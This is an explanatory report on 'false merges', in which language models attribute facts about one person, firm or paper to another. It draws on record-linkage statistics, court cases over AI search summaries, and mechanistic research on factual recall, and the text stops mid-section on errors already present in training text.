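# False merges of sources as a cause of confident error in large language models

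## What is a false merge, and how does it differ from other errors?

A false merge is an error in which a language model treats information about two different entities, contexts or claims as if it were about one. An entity is a particular person, company, place, work or other thing that a name can refer to. Each part of the merged statement may be true in its original context, but the statement as a whole is false, and its wording may not show that the parts were combined. In the opposite error, a false split, the model treats information about one entity as if it were about two.

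A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers collect a very large body of writing, including web pages, books, news, scientific papers and computer code, and split it into words or parts of words called tokens. They then train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Further training on example answers and ratings turns the model into an assistant that answers questions.

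All of a model's sources shape the same weights, and no label survives there to show whether a sentence came from an obituary or a football almanac. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) write in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* that models learn from "surface strings, without stable identifiers". The city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* therefore share the same name in running text, whereas a database would give each its own number.

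Hu and colleagues also state that models natively have no representation of entities, but the missing identifiers aren't enough to show this. Context often settles which Munich a sentence is about, and models are good at using context. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (2021) acknowledges this skill but notes that it is latent and therefore hard to build into a test. Its example is GPT-3, an early large model, which completed "Turing was a famous" with "mathematician" but also with "computer" and "code", which fit the Turing machine instead. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) traces the difficulty to two properties of names. One name can refer to several entities, as "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, which can cause false merges. One entity can also have several names, which can cause false splits.

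False merges can arise whether a model answers from parametric knowledge or from retrieved documents. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without documents in its input. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component first fetches documents for the question and adds them to the input, and the model writes its answer from those. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, used a typical arrangement. For each person's name, their system put the five most relevant 100-word passages from a copy of Wikipedia in the prompt and instructed the model to write a short biography from those passages alone, with citations. When the answer is parametric, any mixing goes back to training. With retrieval, the two entities may appear together in the prompt, because a search for a name can return pages about several people who share it.

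### Entities, contexts and claims

A merge of entities joins two people, places or things. The obvious cause is namesakes, which are different entities with the same or nearly the same name. Suppose there are two women called Anna Brandt, a judge in Graz and a glaciologist in Tromsø who drilled ice cores on Svalbard for three winters. A model that says Judge Anna Brandt of Graz drilled the cores has attributed the glaciologist's work to the judge. Real cases are similar. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models questions such as "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" along with documents about several Michael Jordans, and found that the models often gave ambiguous answers or merged information about different men.

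In a merge of contexts, a model takes a statement that holds for an entity in one date, country or patient group and applies it to the same entity in another, where it does not hold. Suppose a drug's leaflet sets the daily dose at 20 milligrams for adults and 5 for children under twelve. A model that answers 20 milligrams for a nine-year-old has the right drug but gives the leaflet's adult dose.

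A merge of claims combines parts of two statements into one that nobody made. For example, one study might report that people who drink coffee in the evening sleep less, and another study, of different people, that short sleepers have higher blood pressure. A model then writes that a study found higher blood pressure among evening coffee drinkers, although no study measured that. An honest synthesis could also combine the two findings, but it would only suggest that evening coffee could raise blood pressure. The model's sentence is a false merge because it reports a finding that does not exist, and it remains one even if later research supports the suggestion.

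Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* that models merge several facts into false output even when every statement in the training text is true. They link this to questions with several conditions, where some conditions cause the model to overlook the others.

The kinds are not sharply distinct. A company before and after a takeover might count as one entity in two contexts or as two entities, so anyone counting false merges has to decide beforehand how to classify such cases.

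### Errors that look similar

Writers on AI tend to file all false output under "hallucination", which puts false merges under one heading with errors of quite different origin.

In pure fabrication, the model invents something that has no source, such as a court case or statistic that doesn't exist. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into types, reserves "factual fabrication" for wholly invented information and separately lists misattribution, where a quotation or finding is credited to the wrong source. *HAD* (2025) also separates fabrication from "confusion between time periods, individuals, or events", which it classifies as factual inference error. Such confusion is close to a false merge, but the category also includes omitted details and reversed causes and effects, so it can't be used to count false merges.

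The output also does not always show which kind of error produced it. *Beyond Accuracy* gives the example of the statement that Thomas Edison invented the telephone. Text about Alexander Graham Bell may have contributed to this statement, which would make it a false merge, or the model may have simply produced the name of a famous inventor where the sentence called for an inventor.

A false merge also differs from repeating a source's own error. If a newspaper misprints a birth year and the model reproduces it, the model hasn't merged anything. The same is true when the model repeats a web page whose author confused two people with the same name, because the author made the merge and the model only repeated it.

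Outdated facts are harder to distinguish from merges of contexts. A model that names a company's former chief executive as the present one may have no later information, since its training text stops at some date. Hu and colleagues note that any collection of facts drawn from a model will inherit this cutoff, along with outdated beliefs and plain errors. A workable test is whether the model had access to the newer context. If it had only the 2019 figure and gave it as current, the fact is outdated. If its documents gave one figure for 2019 and another for 2025, and it attached the 2019 figure to 2025, it merged two contexts.

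This distinction matters because the usual remedies for other errors do not work on a false merge. A search exposes a fabricated court case, a better source corrects a misprint, and a newer source corrects an outdated fact. But every part of a merged answer may already have a good, current source, so someone who checks the facts one at a time may find nothing wrong.

Chiang and Lee documented a false merge when they asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an openly available model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia covers two people of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. The model's paragraph combined the swimmer's birth with the football figure's death, so it seemed to describe one man who died in his thirties. They found that the paragraph scored 100% on FActScore, a common measure of accuracy that breaks a text into short factual statements,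 checks each one separately against Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Citations don't prevent this kind of error either, because each sentence can cite a page that supports it.

### The same problem in record linkage

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed. Record linkage means deciding which records in one or more files refer to the same entity. Kamat and Gutman (2024) explain in *Analysis of Linked Files* that it is needed when the files share no unique identifier, such as a social security number, and they list "data matching" and "entity resolution" as other names for it. In *An Introduction to Data Linkage*, Harron (2016) traces the term "record linkage" to 1946, when Dunn wrote about joining people's birth and death registrations and called it "assembling the book of life".

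A typical linkage program compares the names, sex, date of birth and postcode on two records, such as one from a hospital file and one from a death register. The less often agreement happens by chance, the more it counts. Two strangers have the same sex about half the time and the same birth month about one time in twelve, so a shared birth month is stronger evidence. The program adds up the evidence into a weight and classifies the pair as a match if the weight exceeds a threshold. Each pair then falls into one of four cells.

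| | Records about the same entity | Records about different entities |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedure joins the pair** | Correct match (A) | False match (B) |
| **Procedure leaves the pair apart** | Missed match (C) | Correct non-match (D) |

In record linkage, a false match corresponds to a false merge, and a missed match to a false split. Doidge, Christen and Harron (2021), in *Quality assessment in data linkage*, describe linked files in which several people's records have "merged" and count as one person, or one person's records have "split" and count as several. Raising the threshold for accepting a match produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. Harron adds that false matches are more typical of large files, where more people happen to share a sex, a birth date and a postcode.

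### Two meanings of "false-match rate"

In this report, the false-match rate is the share of declared matches that are wrong, or B/(A+B). Belin and Rubin defined the term this way in 1995. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (Haque and Mengersen, 2020) gives their definition as one minus the number of true links divided by the number of all links. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and van de Wiel, 2025) calls the same quantity the false discovery rate and proposes a way to estimate it when the true matches are unknown.

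Some fields use the same phrase for a different fraction, B/(B+D), which is the share of non-matching pairs that the procedure wrongly joins. This fraction comes from the theory that Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969, which still underlies most probabilistic linkage. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes it as the probability of linking when the records do not match. The phrase has both meanings even within record linkage. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, by Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019), gives "False Match Rate" as the Fellegi–Sunter name for this second fraction. Biometrics also uses the phrase this way. The glossary entry *False Match Rate (FMR)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the proportion of impostor samples that a system falsely declares to match.

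An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Two files hold 100,000 people each, and 80,000 people appear in both. Comparing every record in one file with every record in the other makes 10 billion pairs. The program declares 80,000 matches, of which 8,000 are wrong. In the second column, the program compares only pairs from the same district, which reduces the number of pairs to 10 million, and it declares the same matches.

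| | Every pair compared | Same-district pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches (A) | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| False matches (B) | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Missed matches (C) | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Correct non-matches (D) | 9,999,912,000 | 9,912,000 |
| Share of declared matches that are wrong, B/(A+B) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of non-matching pairs wrongly joined, B/(B+D) | 0.00008% | 0.08% |

One declared match in ten is wrong, but when every pair is compared, B/(B+D) is below one in a million, about 125,000 times smaller. Comparing only pairs within the same district makes B/(B+D) a thousand times larger, even though the matches stay the same. This is because the fraction depends heavily on how many very unlikely pairs the program compares. Doidge and colleagues note that correct non-matches usually far outnumber the pairs in the other cells, so measures that include D look good but are of little use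 to the analyst. Harron adds that analysts may count non-matches either as pairs or as records in the main file, which gives different denominators.

Even a tiny error rate per pair can produce many false matches. For a biometric search of one sample against N stored ones, NIST gives the chance of a false hit as 1 − (1 − r)^N, where r is the rate per comparison. This is roughly N times r when r is small enough. The formula assumes that the system treats the search as N separate comparisons, as most do. With the table's figures of 100,000 for N and 0.00008% for r, each search has about an 8% chance of a false hit, so searching for all 100,000 records produces the 8,000 false matches.

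### How far the analogy goes

Applying these ideas to language models means treating a model's knowledge, by analogy, as a set of linked records. A model stores no actual records and declares no pairs, so it never compares the judge from Graz with the glaciologist from Tromsø and finds that their weight exceeds a threshold. Cell D also has no clear counterpart, since nobody can list the pairs that a model "left apart", so B/(B+D) does not carry over in any natural way.

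B/(A+B) carries over better because a checker can collect the attributions in a model's answers, meaning the statements that assign something to a named entity. The false-merge rate is the share of a model's attributions to a named entity that rest on information about a different one. It can be hard to tell what information an attribution rests on. With retrieval-augmented generation, the passages are in the prompt, and a checker can often find the one that the stray detail came from. With parametric knowledge, there is no passage to inspect, so the checker must infer where a wrong statement came from. A wrong birth year, for example, will nearly always be the right one for somebody. If it belongs to a namesake, that is good evidence of a merge, though the match could still be chance.

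## What have false merges by deployed systems looked like?

The best-documented false merges come from lawsuits, because a claimant has to preserve what the system wrote and explain why it is wrong. Lawsuits show what forms the error takes, but they can't show how often it occurs, because many cases never reach court. People sue over false reports of a criminal conviction, but not over a harmless mistake, such as being credited with a namesake's tennis trophy. Most people never see what a search engine shows strangers about them, and whether a victim sues also depends on money and local defamation law.

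### A publisher and a firm with a similar name

For many searches, Google displays an "AI Overview" above the ordinary results. Google produces the overview with retrieval-augmented generation, and link icons in the text open the pages cited for each passage.

Two related companies in Munich went to court over such overviews. One is a publishing house with twelve brands that sells its books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. Its subsidiary publishes mainly on technology and history under the name GeraMond. Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google on 28 May to stop making most of the statements the companies had complained about (case 26 O 869/26).

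The search was the shop's name plus "Betrugsmasche", the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggested that word to users who typed the name, which Google did not dispute. On 20 January 2026 the resulting overview began with "Ja" ("yes") and stated that Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious business practices. The rest of the overview, reproduced in the German text of the judgment (LG München I, 2026), associated the shop with "subscription traps" and, in brackets after that phrase, named two other businesses, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH. It then listed signs of the supposed scam and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

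Six days later, the same search produced a different text, which described Verlagshaus24 as "also known as Medienverlag24" and mentioned customers receiving unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

"Also known as" explicitly identifies the two firms as one. Their names share the word *Verlag*, German for a publishing house, and the number 24, which many German online businesses put at the end of their names. A record-linkage program would give little weight to a match on such common elements. The court did not establish why Google's system merged the firms, so the similar names are only a likely explanation. The search word may also have contributed, since it favours pages about scams, regardless of who ran them.

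The remaining difference between the names should have counted against a match. But the system had treated several businesses as one, so their different names looked like evidence of fraud, and the first overview included this as another accusation. It stated that the firm used different names, such as Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH, to make itself harder to identify.

Munich Regional Court I also found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious firm. The first source listed was a law firm's article warning about another business, and it did not mention the publishers. The court concluded that the claim about phone calls and surprise bills clearly rested on this article. The false link could therefore have appeared in the overview even if the article was entirely accurate about its own subject.

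Vetrugno's comment on the ruling, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes such statements as "assertions found nowhere in the cited pages". The judges pointed out that the publishers could not sue the websites, because no website had made the statement. The judges added that Google could have checked the overview against its sources without contacting anyone, but had not done so even after the publishers complained.

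Google argued that it was only displaying information from other people's websites, and that those websites supported some of the statements. It submitted customer reviews complaining of unfriendly service and of subscriptions paid for but not received, and cited forum posts about unjustified payment reminders, late deliveries and changes of name and web address. This defence matters for classifying the error, because an overview can combine real complaints about one company with real warnings about another. The court examined each statement separately.

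| Statement about the publishers | What the court found behind it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| They are connected with the other firms | No linked page makes the connection, and a sworn statement denies it | Prohibited |
| The shop's owner bills people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls | A law firm's article about a different business | Prohibited |
| They lure customers into subscriptions without their knowledge | Reviews about poor service and handling of orders, not about unwitting subscriptions | Prohibited |
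| They demand payment twice, withhold digital content and ignore inquiries | At most, individual reviews by unknown users, which do not prove the claims | Prohibited |
| They often change names to avoid identification | No linked page describes the name changes at issue, and Google did not show that the claim was true | Prohibited |
| They work with a debt collection company | The publishers did not show that this was false | Refused |
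| They sell subscriptions and collect debts by dubious means | In the court's view, a conclusion that readers might draw, not a statement in the overviews | Refused |

Only the first two rows are clear evidence of a false merge. The statements about withheld content and unanswered inquiries may come from reviews of the right company. The court prohibited them because Google had to show that such damaging claims were true and had not done so, not because it found that they were about someone else. The last refusal also rests on a debatable reading of the text, since the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends with a warning about a "known scheme" that sells subscriptions dubiously and collects debts.

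In these interim proceedings, each side had to make its facts credible but did not have to prove them fully. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other firms. Google replied that it had no knowledge of the matter and offered no evidence of a connection, so the court treated the connection as untrue for the purposes of the case. The finding about the linked pages doesn't depend on that rule, since the court only had to compare texts.

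The publishers had first complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews for the same search included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the "dubious" firm mentioned in similar contexts, so the system could by then distinguish the two.

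Google told the court that a machine-learning update had removed the original text. The judges still saw a risk that the text would return, because the overviews vary and Google had given no binding undertaking. On 12 June, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Google would appeal. Three days later, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) also described Google as contesting the decision.

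### A fiddler and a convicted man

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, who has won three Juno Awards, Canada's best-known music prizes. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled a concert he was due to give there on the 19th, after the organisers saw an AI Overview that wrongly described him as a sex offender.

According to a Canadian Press account carried by CKOM, a Canadian radio station, MacIsaac alleged in the lawsuit that followed that the overview described him as convicted of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and as listed on the national sex offender registry. The press accounts paraphrase the overview, so readers can't tell from them how it joined the two biographies or whether it contained any sign of a second person.

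The reports also differ on what the two men had in common. Futurism's *Fiddled With It* refers to another person "who bears the same name", citing *The Globe and Mail*. The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026) relies on the same newspaper but mentions only a shared last name. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) also reports a shared last name, and attributes to MacIsaac the statement that the material came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada. A shared surname is therefore better supported, and Futurism's wording may be a loose description of the same fact.

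If so, the first name alone should have been enough to distinguish the men. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* also places the other person in Newfoundland, a different province from MacIsaac's. But both provinces are in Atlantic Canada, and MacIsaac is a common surname on Cape Breton, so a loose comparison of surname and region could make the two look more similar than they were.

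Google changed the overview after the story came out. In December, Google Canada said in a statement that its summaries change frequently and that it uses cases of misinterpreted web content to improve the system. The First Nation apologised publicly, but it is less clear whether Google did. According to the Lethbridge Herald, MacIsaac said in December that the company had apologised, but in his statement of claim, filed in February 2026, he said it had not offered an apology or a full retraction.

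By then MacIsaac had already lost the concert because of the false statement. He told the Canadian Press that he feared for his safety when he went on stage a few days later. He sued in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for $1.5 million in damages.

In August, 105.9 The Region (2026) reported that the case had ended without a judgment on 29 July through a notice of discontinuance, the document a claimant uses to drop a suit. According to The Canadian Press (2026), neither MacIsaac nor Google immediately responded to requests for comment. Discontinuing a case doesn't show that the claim was wrong, but it means no court compared the overview with the articles behind it, as the judges in Munich did in their case. The explanation that Google's system had used another man's record still rests mainly on MacIsaac's account.

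### Two men called Battle

In an earlier American case, Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in a federal court in Maryland in 2023. Battle is an Air Force veteran who runs an aerospace education business under the name "The Aerospace Professor". He alleged that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had received an eighteen-year sentence for conspiring to wage war against the United States.

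Jeffery and Jeffrey differ only in the order of two letters, which people often get wrong, so the spelling is weak evidence that these are two different men. The middle name is much better evidence, and so are the careers, since a long prison term is hard to reconcile with running an education business.

The AI-written summary, as Battle presented it to the court, described the professor's business and teaching, then introduced the other man's prison sentence with the word "However". That word made the contradiction between the two men's lives look like a surprising turn in one man's life. An ordinary list of search results could also have shown pages about both men, but readers would have had to decide for themselves whether the pages described the same person.

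In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, a private alternative to a trial, without deciding whether Microsoft was liable for the summary. The case is therefore a well-described example, but it includes no judicial finding about how the error arose.

Systems without language models can also confuse people with similar names. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* concerned a credit bureau that had flagged customers as possible matches for people on a government watch list because their names were alike. The bureau labelled its results as potential matches, while Bing's summary, according to Battle, had no such qualification.

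### An author and his subject

*Keene v. Google* concerns an alleged merge of two men with different names. The plaintiff had written about a killer, and he alleges that Google's AI confused him with that killer. The two men appear in the same documents, because text about the plaintiff's writing is also likely to describe the killer's crimes.

A program that compared names could easily tell these two apart. It is harder to work out which person in a passage did what. Suppose a book review names the author in its headline, describes three murders by another man in the next paragraph and then uses "he" for both men. Even if every statement in the review is true and clear to a human reader, a summary can attribute the murders to the author. If the allegation is right, the system could have made this error from a single accurate page.

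This limits what better name matching can achieve. If a search engine had given every person an identification number, the Battle case would have been easier to avoid. In Keene's case, the system would also have had to attach each statement in a document to the right number. Court reporters, biographers and defence lawyers face this risk because their names regularly appear beside descriptions of other people's crimes.

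### References made from two real papers

Merged references are far more ordinary than these disputes. When a user asks a model for literature on a subject, it may credit the title of one real paper to another paper's authors. For example, a reference list might credit Kamat and Gutman's *Analysis of Linked Files* to Harron, who wrote *An Introduction to Data Linkage*. The title would be real, and so would the expert on the subject, but no such publication exists.

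The works share a field and much of their vocabulary, and papers on record linkage often cite the same people. The bibliographic record should distinguish them, because it ties each title to one list of authors, a year and usually a permanent identifier. Separate searches for the title and the author will turn up a paper and a suitable researcher, so a reader can detect the error only by comparing the two fields in the same record.

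In a wholly invented reference, by contrast, neither the title nor the combination of authors matches a real work. Studies that count every incorrect reference as "fabricated" don't separate these from merges. To count merges separately, a checker would have to search for the title and the authors independently, then record whether each belongs to a real work and whether it is the same one. Some cases would still be uncertain, because a famous researcher's name on a real title may not have come from any particular paper.

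Minor errors also need their own category, because a missing co-author, a wrong page number or a wrong year does not show that a second paper was involved. The wrong year may be the date of the preprint, the version that researchers post before a journal publishes the paper.

Merged references rarely lead to a lawsuit, since being credited with someone else's respectable paper does little harm to a person's reputation. An author or editor usually corrects the entry. But the error can mislead readers about who did the work, and a later writer may copy the reference without opening the paper.

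| Case | The two sources | What they shared | What should have kept them apart | What the output contained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers | Pages about the publishers; a law firm's warning about another business | Probably *Verlag* and "24" in the names, and the subject of complaints | Different companies; no page connecting them | "Yes", followed by claims of scams; "also known as Medienverlag24" | Changed overviews; an injunction against most statements; Google announced an appeal |
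| Ashley MacIsaac | The musician's biography; articles about a convicted man | A surname, according to most reports; Atlantic Canada | First name, province and occupation | Convictions for sexual offences and a place on the offender registry, as MacIsaac described it | Google changed the overview; MacIsaac ended his suit in July 2026 |
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | The biographies of Jeffery Battle and Jeffrey Leon Battle | Almost identical names | Middle name, spelling and career | The professor's career, then "However" and the other man's prison sentence, as Battle alleged | The court sent the case to arbitration |
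| *Keene v. Google* | Material about an author and the killer he wrote about | Documents that discuss both | Different names and different roles in the story | An alleged confusion of the author with the killer | The author sued Google |
| Merged references | The bibliographic records of two real papers | A field and its vocabulary | The title and authors recorded for each paper | One paper's title with another paper's authors | Usually a correction, if somebody notices |

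## How can training on mixed text make a model join two different things?

The search engines in the court cases had web pages to draw on, but a model can also make a false merge with no documents in its input. The cause then lies in what the model learned in training or how it recalls it. Researchers have proposed several causes: training text contains names but no identifiers, common facts crowd out rare ones, some of the text already contains merges, and developers remove context when they prepare the text. The evidence is uneven, and very little of it comes from tests with namesakes.

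### How a model recalls a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer then updates. Small units called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds information held in its weights to each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the final token's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

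Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced simple facts through two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 unfinished sentences for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only sentences that the model completed correctly. They describe three steps:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the vector of the last token in its name (here, "Music").
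2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the sentence.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads use the relation to extract one attribute ("Apple") from the name's vector.

To test this, Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens. When they blocked the last token's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, at somewhat earlier layers, reduced the probability by 35% to 45%. They also listed the 50 tokens that scored highest for the name's vector at each layer. In the later layers, nearly half of these tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Joe Montana, an American football quarterback, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The model had gathered these attributes at the name before it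 reached the words that specified which one to give.

Later work complicates the third step. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that models add up contributions from several components, none of which has to be enough alone. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. Some of its attention heads read attributes from the name regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promoted "basketball". Other heads respond to the relation and promote many countries, whoever the person is. The model usually produces the correct country because both kinds of head promote it.

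This suggests how a model could also give an attribute of the wrong person with the same name. For the prompt "Michael Jordan was born in", the birthplace of every Michael Jordan in the training text has some link to the name and is the right type of answer. Chughtai and colleagues did not test this, but their account includes no step for checking which man a birthplace belongs to.

Researchers also disagree about where the attributes are stored. In the experiments of *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), the starting vector of a subject's token came to hold all the subject's attributes, superposed, and the MLP selected the one that fitted the relation. The researchers then gave every subject new random facts, wrote these into the starting vectors and left the MLP unchanged. The MLP still extracted many of the new facts correctly, so it had learned a general way of selecting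 attributes by relation. Geva and colleagues had found far fewer attributes in the starting vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J. The difference may come from the training set-up, since the 2026 paper also found that a model with fixed random starting vectors has to store the facts in its other weights.

### Two people under one name

Neither account of storage gives people with the same name separate places. If two people have exactly the same name and the prompt contains nothing else about them, the tokens and every calculation that follows are identical, so the model has no basis for representing one person rather than the other.

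The training objective shows what a model should learn in that situation. Suppose that "Anna Brandt was born in" occurs ten times in the training text, eight times about the judge and followed by "Graz", and twice about the glaciologist and followed by "Tromsø". If the model gives Graz the probability p and Tromsø the rest, its total loss on these sentences is

−8 log p − 2 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.8. A model trained perfectly on true sentences would therefore answer "Graz" with 80% probability. If it always writes the most probable token, the glaciologist never gets her own birthplace.

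Suppose the model wrote a biography by choosing five attributes independently in these proportions. All five would belong to the same woman with probability 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33%, so about two in three biographies would be false merges. A real model does better because each attribute it writes becomes context for the next. For example, mentioning ice cores makes Tromsø more probable. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably this works for obscure namesakes.

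Models use context fairly well to tell apart well-known entities that share a name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* measured how well the vectors of ambiguous names separate by entity, on a scale where 1 means complete separation. In Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start but clearly separated by layer 8. Each of the five models tested scored between 0.8 and 0.9 at its best layer.

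The set-up was favourable, though, because the researchers entered each sentence twice and measured the name at its second occurrence, when the model had already read the whole sentence. A transformer of this kind reads from left to right, so the vector of a name cannot include words that come after it. If "Anna Brandt, the glaciologist, was born in" is read only once, "glaciologist" comes too late to change the vector of "Brandt", and the model has to combine the two at a later token. The study also excluded entities with fewer than five mentions, and it measured vectors, so it can't show how often the models attached a fact to the wrong entity.

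There is better evidence that a recent model can keep facts about namesakes apart. Hu and colleagues built a database by asking GPT-5.1 for facts about one entity, then about the entities in its answers, and so on. A version that used names as identifiers merged 131,990 entities under 41,275 shared labels. These merges resulted from how the database identified entities, so their number doesn't measure the model's error rate. In the main version, every prompt included a short description, such as "a 2005 historical drama thriller film" for *Munich*. Human checkers judged 94.5% of 200 sampled statements from that database to be true, and in 100 sampled pairs of entries with the same label, the two entries always described different things. So the weights evidently hold separate information about many namesakes, and a short description is often enough to retrieve the right information.

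The most direct test would be to train a model on invented people, some of whom share a name, and count how many biographies it mixes up. Researchers often train small models on invented biographies because they then know every fact the model has seen, but their designs usually exclude namesakes. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) drew 10,000 people from 400 first names and 1,000 last names and required every full name to be unique "to ensure disambiguation". Without that rule, about 125 pairs of people would have shared a name by chance. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also gives everyone a unique full name and puts the name before the attribute in each sentence, so that a model with perfect knowledge could predict every attribute without error. If people shared names, it could not, for the reason the Brandt example gives.

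*Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (November 2026) also gave each person a unique full name. It used every combination of 40 first names and 50 surnames once, which produced 2,000 people, with 40 sharing each surname. The researchers also grouped the people into households of two with the same address. Researchers could use these data to test whether a model confuses housemates or people with similar names, but not what happens when two people have the same full name.

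### Common facts crowd out rare ones

In the Brandt example, the model favors the judge because more sentences are about her. Researchers had linked frequency to factual errors before anyone studied merges. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in the training text. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from about 25% on questions with ten relevant documents to more than 55% on questions with ten thousand. The same year, Cheongwoong Kang and Jaesik Choi showed that models tend to choose a word that often occurs near the subject instead of the correct answer. These studies explain why models fail on rare facts, but such a failure isn't necessarily a merge, because the model may be guessing.

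Work on knowledge overshadowing comes closer, since it counts cases where the model answers a different question from the one asked. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" had outweighed "singer".

Their experiments use pairs of statements that share most of their words. For example, "Happy New" continues with "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". The shared word is "Happy", and the distinguishing words are "New" and "Groundhog". In the training data, the common statement occurs m times for every n occurrences of the rare one. The researchers measure how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt ("Happy Groundhog Year") and divide this by how often it gives that answer to the common prompt, where it is correct. This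 ratio is the relative hallucination rate, R.

They trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of this form and varied one quantity at a time:

- the popularity ratio P = m/n, from 2 to 100;
- the length ratio L, which is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone, from 1 to 100;
- the model size S, from 160 million to 13 billion weights.

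In each case R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity. For popularity, the fitted law is

R(P) = α log(P/P_c),

where α and P_c are constants estimated from the data. The laws for L and S have the same form with their own constants. Every doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so the step from 2:1 to 4:1 does as much damage as the step from 50:1 to 100:1. Zhang and colleagues then used the lines fitted to artificial data to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on questions in ordinary language about invented facts. On average the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate. If the actual rate was 25%, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 23% or 27%.

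That is good evidence that an imbalance in true training statements can produce false combinations, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in deployed systems. The main text plots the fitted lines but does not give the constants. The law also cannot hold without limit, because the error rate can't exceed 100%.

The finding that larger models overshadow more deserves particular caution. The training set had fewer than 20 million tokens, so the largest model had more than 600 weights per training token. Ordinary training uses many more tokens than weights, and large models may behave differently under those conditions. The models tested were also small by current standards.

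The law predicts that adding identifying details to a question will help when two people share a name. Suppose a question about the glaciologist has nine tokens that would fit either woman and one that identifies her. Then L is 10. With three identifying tokens, L falls to 12/3, or 4, and R should fall with it. The law doesn't apply to a bare name, which has no distinguishing words to overshadow. Nobody has reported a fit of the law to people who share a name.

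One of the paper's examples is a merged reference, a familiar error. When asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. The correct author is Yi Tay. The explanation is plausible: "scaling laws" is the part of the title that occurs most often, and the rest had too little influence on the answer.

An intervention supports the same explanation. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues looked for overshadowing by deleting one condition from a question. If the probabilities of the next tokens hardly changed, the model had been ignoring that condition. The 2025 method, CoDA, also deletes the ignored words, then subtracts the influence of the shortened question from that of the full one. On the researchers' own artificial test, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5% for the open model Mistral-7B,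 with no further training. About half of the answers were still wrong, but the gain indicates that in many cases the model had learned the rare fact and failed to use it.

### Merges already in the training text

Sometimes the merge happens before training. The best-known example is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Biologists speak of vegetative cells, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, but the combined phrase has no meaning.

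A pseudonymous Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper and commented on it online in November 2022. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, published in February 2025, reported nearly two dozen papers that contained it. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, suggested that the phrase came from a two-column article from 1959, where "vegetative" is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them. Magazinov speculated that a language model had learned the phrase from this text and generated it for people producing fake papers.

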